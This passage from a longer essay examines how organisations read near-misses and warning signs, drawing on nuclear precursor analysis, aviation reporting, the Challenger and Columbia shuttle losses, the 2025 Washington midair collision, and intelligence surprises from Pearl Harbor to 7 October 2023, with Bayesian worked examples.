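The total is too high because analysts set a failed generator's probability of failure to 1 but leave a working generator's above 0. If they also add the scores for generators found broken in tests, they count the same path again. Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their rate could be interpreted in different ways because the method mixed observed events with general failure probabilities. Giving every power failure the same score of 0.0001 would produce the right total here, but analysts could no longer tell which plants had come closest to an accident.

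Missing accident paths cause the opposite error. A score includes only the ways an event could get worse that are in the plant's model. According to the NRC, all of its plant models included earthquakes by the end of 2017 and high winds from 2020, but most still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. For those hazards, analysts must rely on the plant owners' studies and their own judgement.

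Some events don't fit the models. Sattison reports that from 1990 to 1992 the programme scored 84 precursors but set aside 149 other potentially significant events, mostly because they were impractical to analyse. He advises against using the annual reports to judge long-term trends because the methods and selection rules changed so often.

Precursors can still expose errors in a model. The National Academy of Engineering points out that if analysts model two failures as independent but reports show them repeatedly happening together, the assumption is wrong. An event that analysts cannot place on any tree may also reveal a missing path. Finding these errors may be more useful than estimating the accident rate, because engineers can correct the model without knowing exactly how likely an accident is.

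Analysts also need to hear about the events. Sattison considers compliance with reporting rules in the nuclear industry almost complete, since the NRC has inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties. But plants do not usually have to file a report when only one part of a duplicated system fails. Analysts can therefore miss periods when two such faults overlapped, which are often the most dangerous. Inspection reports fill some of these gaps.

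### Reporting without a full model

Aviation has a way to learn from precursors without an event tree. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the company had no established way to warn other airlines.

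The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from across the industry. NASA runs it, so people can report mistakes without going directly to the regulator that might punish them. A pilot who finds an instruction confusing can report it without knowing how likely it is to cause a crash. Staff can then warn other crews or ask for a clearer instruction.

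Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes under agreements with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A committee with members from the airline, the regulator and usually a union reviews each report and proposes a remedy. The programmes generally favour correction over punishment, but they do not protect people who falsify information or fly drunk. Airlines also analyse routine flight data, which can reveal problems that no one noticed or wanted to report. The National Academy of Engineering credited these efforts with changes to pilot training, procedures and equipment, but knew of no comprehensive comparison of the costs and benefits of precursor programmes.

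Voluntary reports do not give an accident rate. If reports of near-collisions double, there may be twice as many near-collisions, or pilots may have become more willing to report them. People may stay silent because they fear blame, want to protect a colleague or have no time to fill in a form. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid written records, since a report showing they knew of a danger can increase their liability after an accident.

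Organisations must also decide how serious an event has to be before it is reported. A strict definition keeps the number of reports manageable but can exclude dangers nobody anticipated, while a loose one can bring in more reports than staff can handle. In the early 2000s the aviation reporting system received about 2,900 reports a month and had the resources to log only 15% to 20% of them. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology or one without a quantitative risk model. It recommends that even strict systems accept reports of unexpected events that seem severe, because a single hidden flaw can make a technology much less safe than its designers believed.

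## When near-misses are taken as proof of safety

A near-miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. Precursor analysts treat such an event as a warning and score it, but people who come through one often conclude that the system must be fairly safe because it survived. Bayes' rule can show which interpretation is right in a particular case.

Before the loss of Challenger in January 1986, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

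The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% (0.99^24) if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were. The ratio is about 1.3, so someone who began with even odds should have ended up 56% confident in the managers' estimate. By the rule of three, the same flights ruled out only failure rates above about 12%.

The state of the returning boosters was much stronger evidence. Engineers recovered and examined the boosters from 23 of those flights. On seven of the 23 flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between booster segments. Suppose a sound joint would show such damage on 1 flight in 1,000 and an unsound one on 3 in 10. A single flight with damage then multiplies the odds that the joint is unsound by 300. A flight without damage divides those odds by only 1.4, so it takes about 16 undamaged flights to cancel one with damage. An engineer who began with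 odds of 1,000 to 1 that the joint was sound would be down to about 3 to 1 after the first flight with damage.

If the damage has a harmless cause that keeps recurring, the next six cases add less evidence than the first. NASA came to believe the damage had such a cause, but the safe landings were poor evidence for it, because crews would nearly always land safely even if the joint failed on 1 flight in 100.

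A near-miss is evidence of safety when a safeguard met the danger it was built for and stopped it with room to spare. Suppose a good flood wall holds against a certain flood 99 times in 100 and a poor one holds half the time. If the wall holds, the odds that it is a good one roughly double. The estimated total risk may still rise if the flood shows that floods are more common than anyone thought. If the river rose but the rain happened to stop before the water reached the wall, we learn that the river can rise that far but nothing about the wall.

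### Challenger

Two O-rings sealed each joint. When the booster ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring tightly into the gap, and the second was a backup. The design did not allow for hot gas eroding either ring, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In January 1985, after a launch at 53°F (12°C), they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. A few months later, a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, burned through and its backup eroded. NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for every later flight.

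Officials justified flying by noting that erosion on the January 1985 flight had reached a third of the ring's radius, while a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that engineers use the term for spare strength in something that is working as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings were not meant to erode, and nobody knew why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

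NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which engineers had fitted to data without fully understanding the physics. The data points ranged from half to twice the values on the fitted curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising even without the model's other uncertainties.

To find out whether the boosters were a special case, Feynman looked at the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a cracked blade as a failure and certified an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without a failure. NASA first applied this rule to components instead of whole engines. It then set the limit for one set of blades at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which engineers had already found cracks. Finally, it counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely. "With this definition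 no engine has yet failed," Feynman wrote. He granted that the cracks might grow slowly enough to be safe, but only three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and they had no experience of a colder launch. NASA officials replied that gas had also blown past a rubber ring on a flight at 75°F, so the data did not show that cold was to blame. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. It was 36°F at liftoff (Hond, 2025, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*), and the shuttle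 broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

That evening's argument focused on flights with damaged rings. The seven such flights, launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no obvious trend with temperature. A trend appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

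Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a curve to all 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut this to about 2%. The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and because they already knew which joint had failed. But Thiokol's engineers could have compared the cold flights with the warm ones by hand that evening.

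### How a departure becomes normal

Many readers of the commission's report concluded that managers had known the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with that view, expecting to find what she calls "amoral, calculating managers". After reading the original documents in the National Archives she rejected it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she described a process she named the normalization of deviance, by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal. For the O-rings, it had five steps:

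1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They reported it formally as an added risk.
3. They studied it, found an explanation and often made a repair.
4. A review accepted the remaining risk and recorded the reasons.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, and the damage that the review had accepted became the standard for judging the next case.

Nobody had to break a rule. Each decision departed only slightly from the last, and each was documented. Pressure to keep flying made it hard to halt flights, and senior officials saw only summaries that left out most of the doubts.

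The two accounts call for different remedies. If managers gambled knowingly, NASA could punish them and appoint more careful people. On Vaughan's account, NASA's own procedures led managers to sincerely believe the risk was acceptable, and careful successors following the same procedures would probably have come to believe it too.

Critics think Vaughan leaves out too much conflict. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that her emphasis on culture hides the use of power, since managers overruled engineers who had said no. The historian of technology Alexander Brown, in a NASA volume of essays, likewise traces both shuttle accidents to a split between the managers who controlled the programme and the engineers who maintained and analysed the spacecraft. Feynman's figures fit that reading, because a thousandfold disagreement about the risk is hard to reconcile with a single shared culture.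 Vaughan's account seems stronger on the five years of accepted erosion than on the evening before the launch, although even then the engineers lost the argument partly because NASA expected numbers and they had few.

The same thing happened with Columbia. The shuttle's external fuel tank had a coating of insulating foam, and NASA's specifications did not allow pieces of it to hit the orbiter. Pieces came off anyway on 65 of the 79 flights for which investigators later found usable pictures. Crews kept returning safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. It called such a problem "in-family", meaning one it had seen and understood before.

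The piece of foam that struck Columbia's left wing in January 2003 came from a part of the tank that had shed foam on at least six earlier flights. At the 95% confidence level, six harmless foam losses are consistent with a chance as high as 39% that the next will be fatal. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned the request down. Hot gas entered through the hole the foam had made during launch, and seven more people died during re-entry. The shuttle program made 135 flights in all and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right.

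### Experiments on near-misses

Case studies of disasters leave out the organisations that ignored a near-miss and never came to harm. Dillon and Tinsley tested the effect directly in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), asking students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near-miss as after a success, and differently after a failure, so an outcome that depended on luck changed their view of the manager's competence.

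In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, students operated a simulated vehicle day by day, with estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everybody the same failure data but gave one group an extra paragraph about past near-misses. People with near-miss information took more risk. They felt safer, though they would not necessarily have stated a lower probability of failure if asked.

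That finding is evidence against the most charitable explanation, that people were sensibly updating on a good record. Someone doing that would lower their estimate of the probability first and feel safer as a result. The finding also suggests that showing people the correct probability may not help much, since they may already accept it.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked about 100 business students and other volunteers with an interest in risk to imagine that they had just bought a house in a hurricane area, and to decide whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near-miss the year before, and the last heard of near-misses in each of the past three seasons (ASIS International, *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations*,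 2011). People who knew of near-misses were less inclined to buy insurance, and according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, risk experts behaved much like the general public.

The effect depends on how people understand the event. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near-misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may think the house is well placed, or that only a tree saved it. In the experiments, people were more willing to protect themselves after a near-miss that included details of the harm it had almost caused than after one that left no trace. Dillon thinks these details change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is.

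The evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 Florida residents in 2019 while Dorian, then a Category 5 hurricane, was heading for them, and 255 of the same households some months after it missed. Their worry about flooding fell. But worry would fall after any storm passed, and the survey had no comparison group that had never faced the threat, so the drop is weak evidence of complacency.

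*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews farm-accident research in which close calls sometimes made farmers more careful and sometimes less. Personality also affects how people respond. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used answers from 298 people to build a ten-question scale of how readily someone sees a near-miss as a warning, and the scale predicted their responses to an imagined disaster. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near-misses reassuring. The experiments have produced similar results several times, but most used imagined situations, and most were run by the same few researchers.

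### Airlines and the Washington collision

Organisations can do better than individuals if they have a routine for dealing with close calls. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines learned from near-misses between 1990 and 2007 when the event belonged to a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. The airlines tended not to learn from other near-misses.

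One of their examples is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach that crews called a "slam dunk". Such approaches had worked before, so they had not looked like near-misses.

Even a good count of close calls needs interpreting. Georgetown McDonough School of Business's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives one month of ground-radar data from four airports, showing how often two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column divides these cases by the number of times aircraft came near each other.

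| Airport | Cases | Interactions | Cases per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Atlanta had the most cases but a slightly lower rate than Minneapolis. Memphis had by far the highest rate, but with only five cases. None of the airports had a collision that month. Madsen and his co-authors ask whether Atlanta's 21 cases indicate danger or skill at handling aircraft close together. We can't tell from the numbers, so someone would have to find out whether controllers had intended the aircraft to be that close, just as engineers should have asked whether the O-rings were meant to erode.

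On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed the records and found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

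Those 85 events without a collision were poor evidence of safety. If each had carried a 1% chance of a collision, the chance of getting through all of them would still have been 43%. Yet at about 26 such events a year, that risk would mean a collision roughly every four years.

Both of the airline study's conditions seem to have been met. People in aviation recognise mid-air collisions as a type of accident, and airliners carry a warning system because such collisions have killed people. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, reports that crews near the airport received instructions from this system to climb or descend about 15 times a month. People also filed more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters, describing crowded airspace, radio problems and helicopters flying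 too high.

But no single organisation put this information together and acted on it. The FAA had designed the helicopter route, the Army was among those flying it, and the airlines' approach path crossed it. Helicopter operators did not know when they had set off an airliner's warning system. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its safety records showed no near-misses there. An informal working group proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them. When Congress added ten daily flights in 2024, lawmakers apparently did not know about the FAA's data on close calls, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

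The airline study looked at companies that can change their own procedures, so the collision does not refute it. But the collision suggests a further condition, that whoever sees the near-misses must also be able to remove the danger or reach someone who can. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* says the probable cause included the position of the route, the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations, and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Relying on pilots in this way is especially prone to false reassurance, because it appears to have worked each time two aircraft pass safely.

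### Judging warnings after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think that its ending had been the likely one all along.

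The same bias affects how people read accident reports. When Columbia was lost, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force for critical parts of the shuttle, but an investigator who already knows the cause can go straight to the foam. The 15,214 close encounters counted at Washington include any pair of aircraft within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which may be unremarkable at a busy airport. The NTSB's first estimates conflicted with later ones because there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

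Hindsight bias does not excuse the O-ring decisions, because engineers had objected in writing months before the accident and again the evening before the launch. A fair test of the Washington data would compare the airport with others that had similar traffic and no collision. The NTSB has asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of every such encounter, which would let analysts make that comparison before the next accident.

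## Recognising warnings before a surprise attack

A government planning a surprise attack hides its preparations, whereas nobody was trying to hide the close encounters near Washington. The government may also stage harmless preparations until its enemy stops reacting to them. The enemy's analysts have to pick out the real warnings from a mass of reports that mostly point to other conclusions.

### Pearl Harbor

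On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. American code breakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. According to Inside Science, they had worked out how the Japanese cipher machine operated without ever seeing one. They called the decoded messages Magic. In November 1941 Magic showed that Tokyo had given its negotiators in Washington a deadline. In an earlier message, Tokyo had asked the Japanese consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each.

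The offices of only ten people, including the president's, could read Magic, and the commanders in Hawaii were not among them. On 27 November Washington warned both commanders that war might be near, but the navy's message named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets. General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, guarded against sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, which made them easy to bomb.

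The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied these events in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), working largely from 39 volumes of congressional hearings. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, she used "signals" for information that pointed to what happened and "noise" for the many conflicting reports that pointed to other outcomes, such as a Japanese attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, and American planners doubted that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

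Under these definitions, nobody can be sure which reports are signals until the attack has happened. Hindsight bias then makes the warnings look obvious. Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships at Panama and Manila, and if Japan had attacked the Panama Canal instead, historians would now quote the reports from Panama and regard the Honolulu message as noise.

The historian David Kahn later objected that no intercept had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's navy kept its plan out of the diplomatic messages, and the Americans could not yet read enough of its naval code. If he is right, better analysis might have made an attack on Hawaii look more likely but could not have made anyone certain. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people fail "to rise to the occasion until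 they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Radar engineers formulated mathematically the question of how sure an operator should be before raising the alarm. A faint mark on the screen could be an aircraft or a flock of birds. Raising the alarm for an aircraft is a hit, and raising it for birds is a false alarm. The threshold is how strong the mark must be before the operator raises the alarm. An operator with a lower threshold will catch more aircraft but also raise more false alarms.

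Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system catches 90% of attacks and sounds on 1% of quiet days. In 10,000 days, or about 27 years, we should expect one attack and 100 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

The system is accurate, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false, because quiet days far outnumber days with an attack. Raising the threshold for an alarm leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. The table is based on the assumption that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve on quiet days and another, with a higher average, on days with an attack.

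| Quiet days with a false alarm | False alarms | Attacks caught | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 a year | 98% | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 4 a year | 90% | 1 in 110 |
| 0.1% | 1 every 3 years | 70% | 1 in 15 |
| 0.01% | 1 every 27 years | 46% | 1 in 3 |

A commander who wants alarms to be right a third of the time will miss more than half of all attacks. But an alarm can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. If the chance of an attack is 0.9%, going on alert makes sense when the damage it would prevent is more than about 110 times the harm the alert itself causes. Cancelling a weekend's leave easily meets that standard if the attack could kill a thousand people, but calling up the whole army four times a year might not.

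Adding independent indicators makes a warning more reliable much faster than moving the threshold does. Each alarm from the system in the example multiplies the odds of an attack by 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01). If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also sounds, the chance of an attack rises to 45%, and with a third it reaches 99%. A commander who waited for all three alarms would catch only 73% of attacks. The commander could instead take minor precautions after the first alarm and major ones after the second.

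As with backup generators, a common cause can make this calculation wrong. A large military exercise can trigger false alarms in both systems, because troops move, radio traffic rises and leave is cancelled at the same time. If the second system gives a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, two alarms together mean an attack only 1.6% of the time. An attacker can exploit this by disguising preparations as an exercise.

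### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had a theory, later known as "the Conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory rested partly on good information from a highly placed Egyptian agent. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight without those weapons.

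Analysts who believed in the theory could use it to explain almost anything they saw. They thought the Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal were on an exercise and that Syria was reinforcing its front because it feared an Israeli attack. When the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries, the analysts had no good explanation, but they still rated war unlikely. They used the theory to interpret each report and seldom asked whether the reports together counted against it.

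Earlier alerts had made warnings less believable. In the spring of 1973 Israel spent heavily preparing for a war that did not come, and the head of military intelligence, who had doubted the danger, seemed to have been right. Egypt had also repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home.

Some loss of trust after false alarms is reasonable, but how much depends on how many false alarms a person expected. The system in the example would give about 11 in three years. A minister who expected half of its alarms to be right would put the chance of 11 false alarms in a row at about 1 in 2,000, and would conclude that the system was broken even though it was working as designed.

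### Whether surprise is inevitable

In 1978 the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* that no reform would end intelligence failures. He traced the worst of them mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also thought that most remedies create new problems as they solve old ones. For example, analysts who always plan for the worst case will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and their leaders may stop listening. In terms of the table, such a reform moves the threshold without improving the evidence. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of his later book, agrees that better analytic procedures cannot reliably prevent failure.

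After the Hamas attack of 2023, the military historian Azar Gat wrote in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024) that every twentieth-century attempt to begin a war with a surprise attack had succeeded. He counts about a dozen cases. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 attempts are still compatible with defenders preventing up to 22% of surprise attacks. The list also leaves out attacks that a government called off because its enemy was alert.

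Betts's critics think that most surprises come from mistaken assumptions or from ignoring good information, and that organisations can correct both. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, points to successful warnings. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, predicted the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, which gave Israel time to stockpile oil. The United States and Britain warned Ukraine of Russia's 2022 invasion and its planned date. But Ukraine's leadership discounted the warning, which is the kind of failure Betts thought hardest to correct.

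Gat replied to Barnea that an incomplete warning can still be useful. Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence reported the Syrian build-up but judged that Syria would not attack. The army increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, and it called up reservists on the morning of the attack after the Egyptian agent warned that war was coming. Gat thinks Syria would have taken the Heights without these steps.

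### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence into Israel. Its fighters and others who crossed with them killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israel had known of a Hamas plan for such an invasion since 2018, and in May 2022 it obtained a more detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall".

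Most senior officers believed that Hamas did not want a war, so they regarded the plan as a guide for building up its forces. The army's chief of staff had never heard of the plan. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, only two or three junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them, a sergeant known as V., wrote to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes one officer's response to V.'s warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

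The night before Hamas attacked, Israeli intelligence received at least five warning signs. The best known was that Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards in dozens of mobile phones in Gaza. Officials found a plausible explanation for each sign, usually that similar things had happened before, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They also worried that moving troops would reveal how they had obtained the information. At 3:03 a.m. the domestic security service, Shin Bet, warned other agencies that the phones "could point to Hamas offensive activity", but the army did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on the Gaza border.

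Treating the signs separately was a serious mistake. Suppose an officer was 95% sure that Hamas did not want a war, and each sign was twice as likely if that belief was wrong. One sign would lower the officer's confidence to about 90%, and five independent signs would lower it to 37%. A Hamas exercise could have produced several of the signs at once, so the officer's confidence should have fallen by less than this, but even a modest fall would have justified waking the soldiers.

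The earlier SIM activations were also less reassuring than they seemed. Shin Bet dismissed the 45 cards it counted partly because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time of year in 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Ilnai's *The signs were there* (2024) adds that Hamas had also activated cards at Passover that year. Israeli investigators later concluded that Hamas had been close to attacking on several earlier holidays, including Passover 2022 (Ynetnews) and the autumn holidays of 2022 (Zitun, *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*). If those accounts are right, at least some of the supposed false alarms may have been near-misses.

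Inquiries disagree about how much anyone knew. An army inquiry published in February 2025 found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. That finding is hard to reconcile with V.'s warnings. In November 2025, a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's inquiries and judged some of them unsatisfactory, concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. According to Israel National News, the committee believed that professional analysis of the intelligence the army already had could have led to an alert. There were also gaps in that intelligence, since Israel had few spies in Gaza and did not track lower-ranking Hamas commanders.

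These findings support the view that officers could have corrected many of the mistakes. Someone could have told the chief of staff about the plan, and told the officers who read the 2022 version that Hamas had been developing it since at least 2018. But Betts claimed only that some failures would always occur, not that each was unavoidable, and the attack also supports his view. In July 2022 General Yaron Finkelman said that Hamas could achieve surprise only by disguising its preparations as an exercise, or if Israel took them for a defensive reaction. By 7 October he was in charge of the Gaza front, and Zitun reports that at 3 a.m. he made both mistakes. Milshtein (2026) points out in *50 years and one day* that Israel had studied 1973 for decades and still repeated many of the same patterns.

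We can't fairly judge the officers who dismissed V without knowing how many equally confident warnings about Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank came to nothing in the same period.

The role of political leaders is less clear. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning, and that in 2023 those priorities reinforced the army's mistaken view. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. In September 2026 the newspaper Haaretz reported that the president of the United Arab Emirates had warned Netanyahu days before the attack. Netanyahu denies this and says he will sue (Kelly and Rozanes, 2026, *Netanyahu suing Haaretz over reporting on Oct. 7 warning*).

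Turgeman's committee did not examine dealings between the army and politicians. In November 2026 Israel's new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a state commission of inquiry that could examine them, but the bill needs three more readings. According to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026), the commission would have a year to publish an interim report.

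### Proposed remedies

A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Israel's army tried a version of this in September 2023, just before the attack, when it set up "red teams" to question, among other things, the belief that Hamas did not want a war. At the end of the month the teams largely agreed with that belief, and their next conclusions were due in November. One hurried attempt cannot settle whether the method works, but it shows a likely weakness. People who read the same reports and work in the same organisation as everybody else tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the view is right.

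Analysts could instead agree in advance which warning indicators, or how many together, will trigger a given precaution. This would have helped with the SIM cards, because an agreed number would have settled beforehand what counted as unusual. Shin Bet found about as many cards as the year before, whereas Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes far more cards over a wider area. A rule to reinforce the border whenever dozens of cards came on at once would apparently have meant only a few alerts in two years. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because nobody knew then that SIM cards would be the indicator to watch. An enemy who discovers the rule can also avoid triggering it, or trigger it repeatedly until the defenders abandon it.

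Separate warning staffs have proved hard to keep. After the 1973 war, a commission of inquiry recommended that Israel's prime minister have an intelligence adviser independent of the army. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, took the post but resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and cooperation. Barnea reports that nobody has held it since. The United States abolished its senior post for warning in 2011 on the grounds that every analyst should warn, but Hanauer and Connell found that analysts receive little or no training in it. Neither case shows whether such a staff would prevent surprises. The army's inquiry into the night of 6 October offers some support, since it found that one authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. A separate staff would need access to all the reports, which the commanders in Hawaii did not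 have.

All of these remedies also depend on junior staff speaking up. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by the October Council, which represents many victims' families. In August 2026 the council cited soldiers and security officials who said that personnel still feared raising warnings. The council is campaigning for a state inquiry, so its report is not a neutral survey.

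Gat proposes keeping enough forces ready at all times that a surprise cannot become a total catastrophe. He accepts that no country can stay on high alert permanently. The extra tanks on the Golan Heights are good evidence that a limited precaution can matter a great deal. But planners still have to decide how large an attack those forces should be able to withstand. For Gaza, the army's worst-case scenario was about 70 attackers crossing at two places, but about 5,000 people came through the fence.

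## Hazards predicted from theory before any harm

Scientists have sometimes inferred a danger without any reports of it, by working out from physics, chemistry or biology what would happen if people did something new. The same kind of reasoning can also rule a danger out. In both cases the conclusion depends on the theory and on the assumptions scientists add to it, and they usually can't check the conclusion by trying the dangerous thing.

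### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley, California, that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The bomb could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released could heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, went to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's work in Chicago. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men concluded that they needed more experiments.

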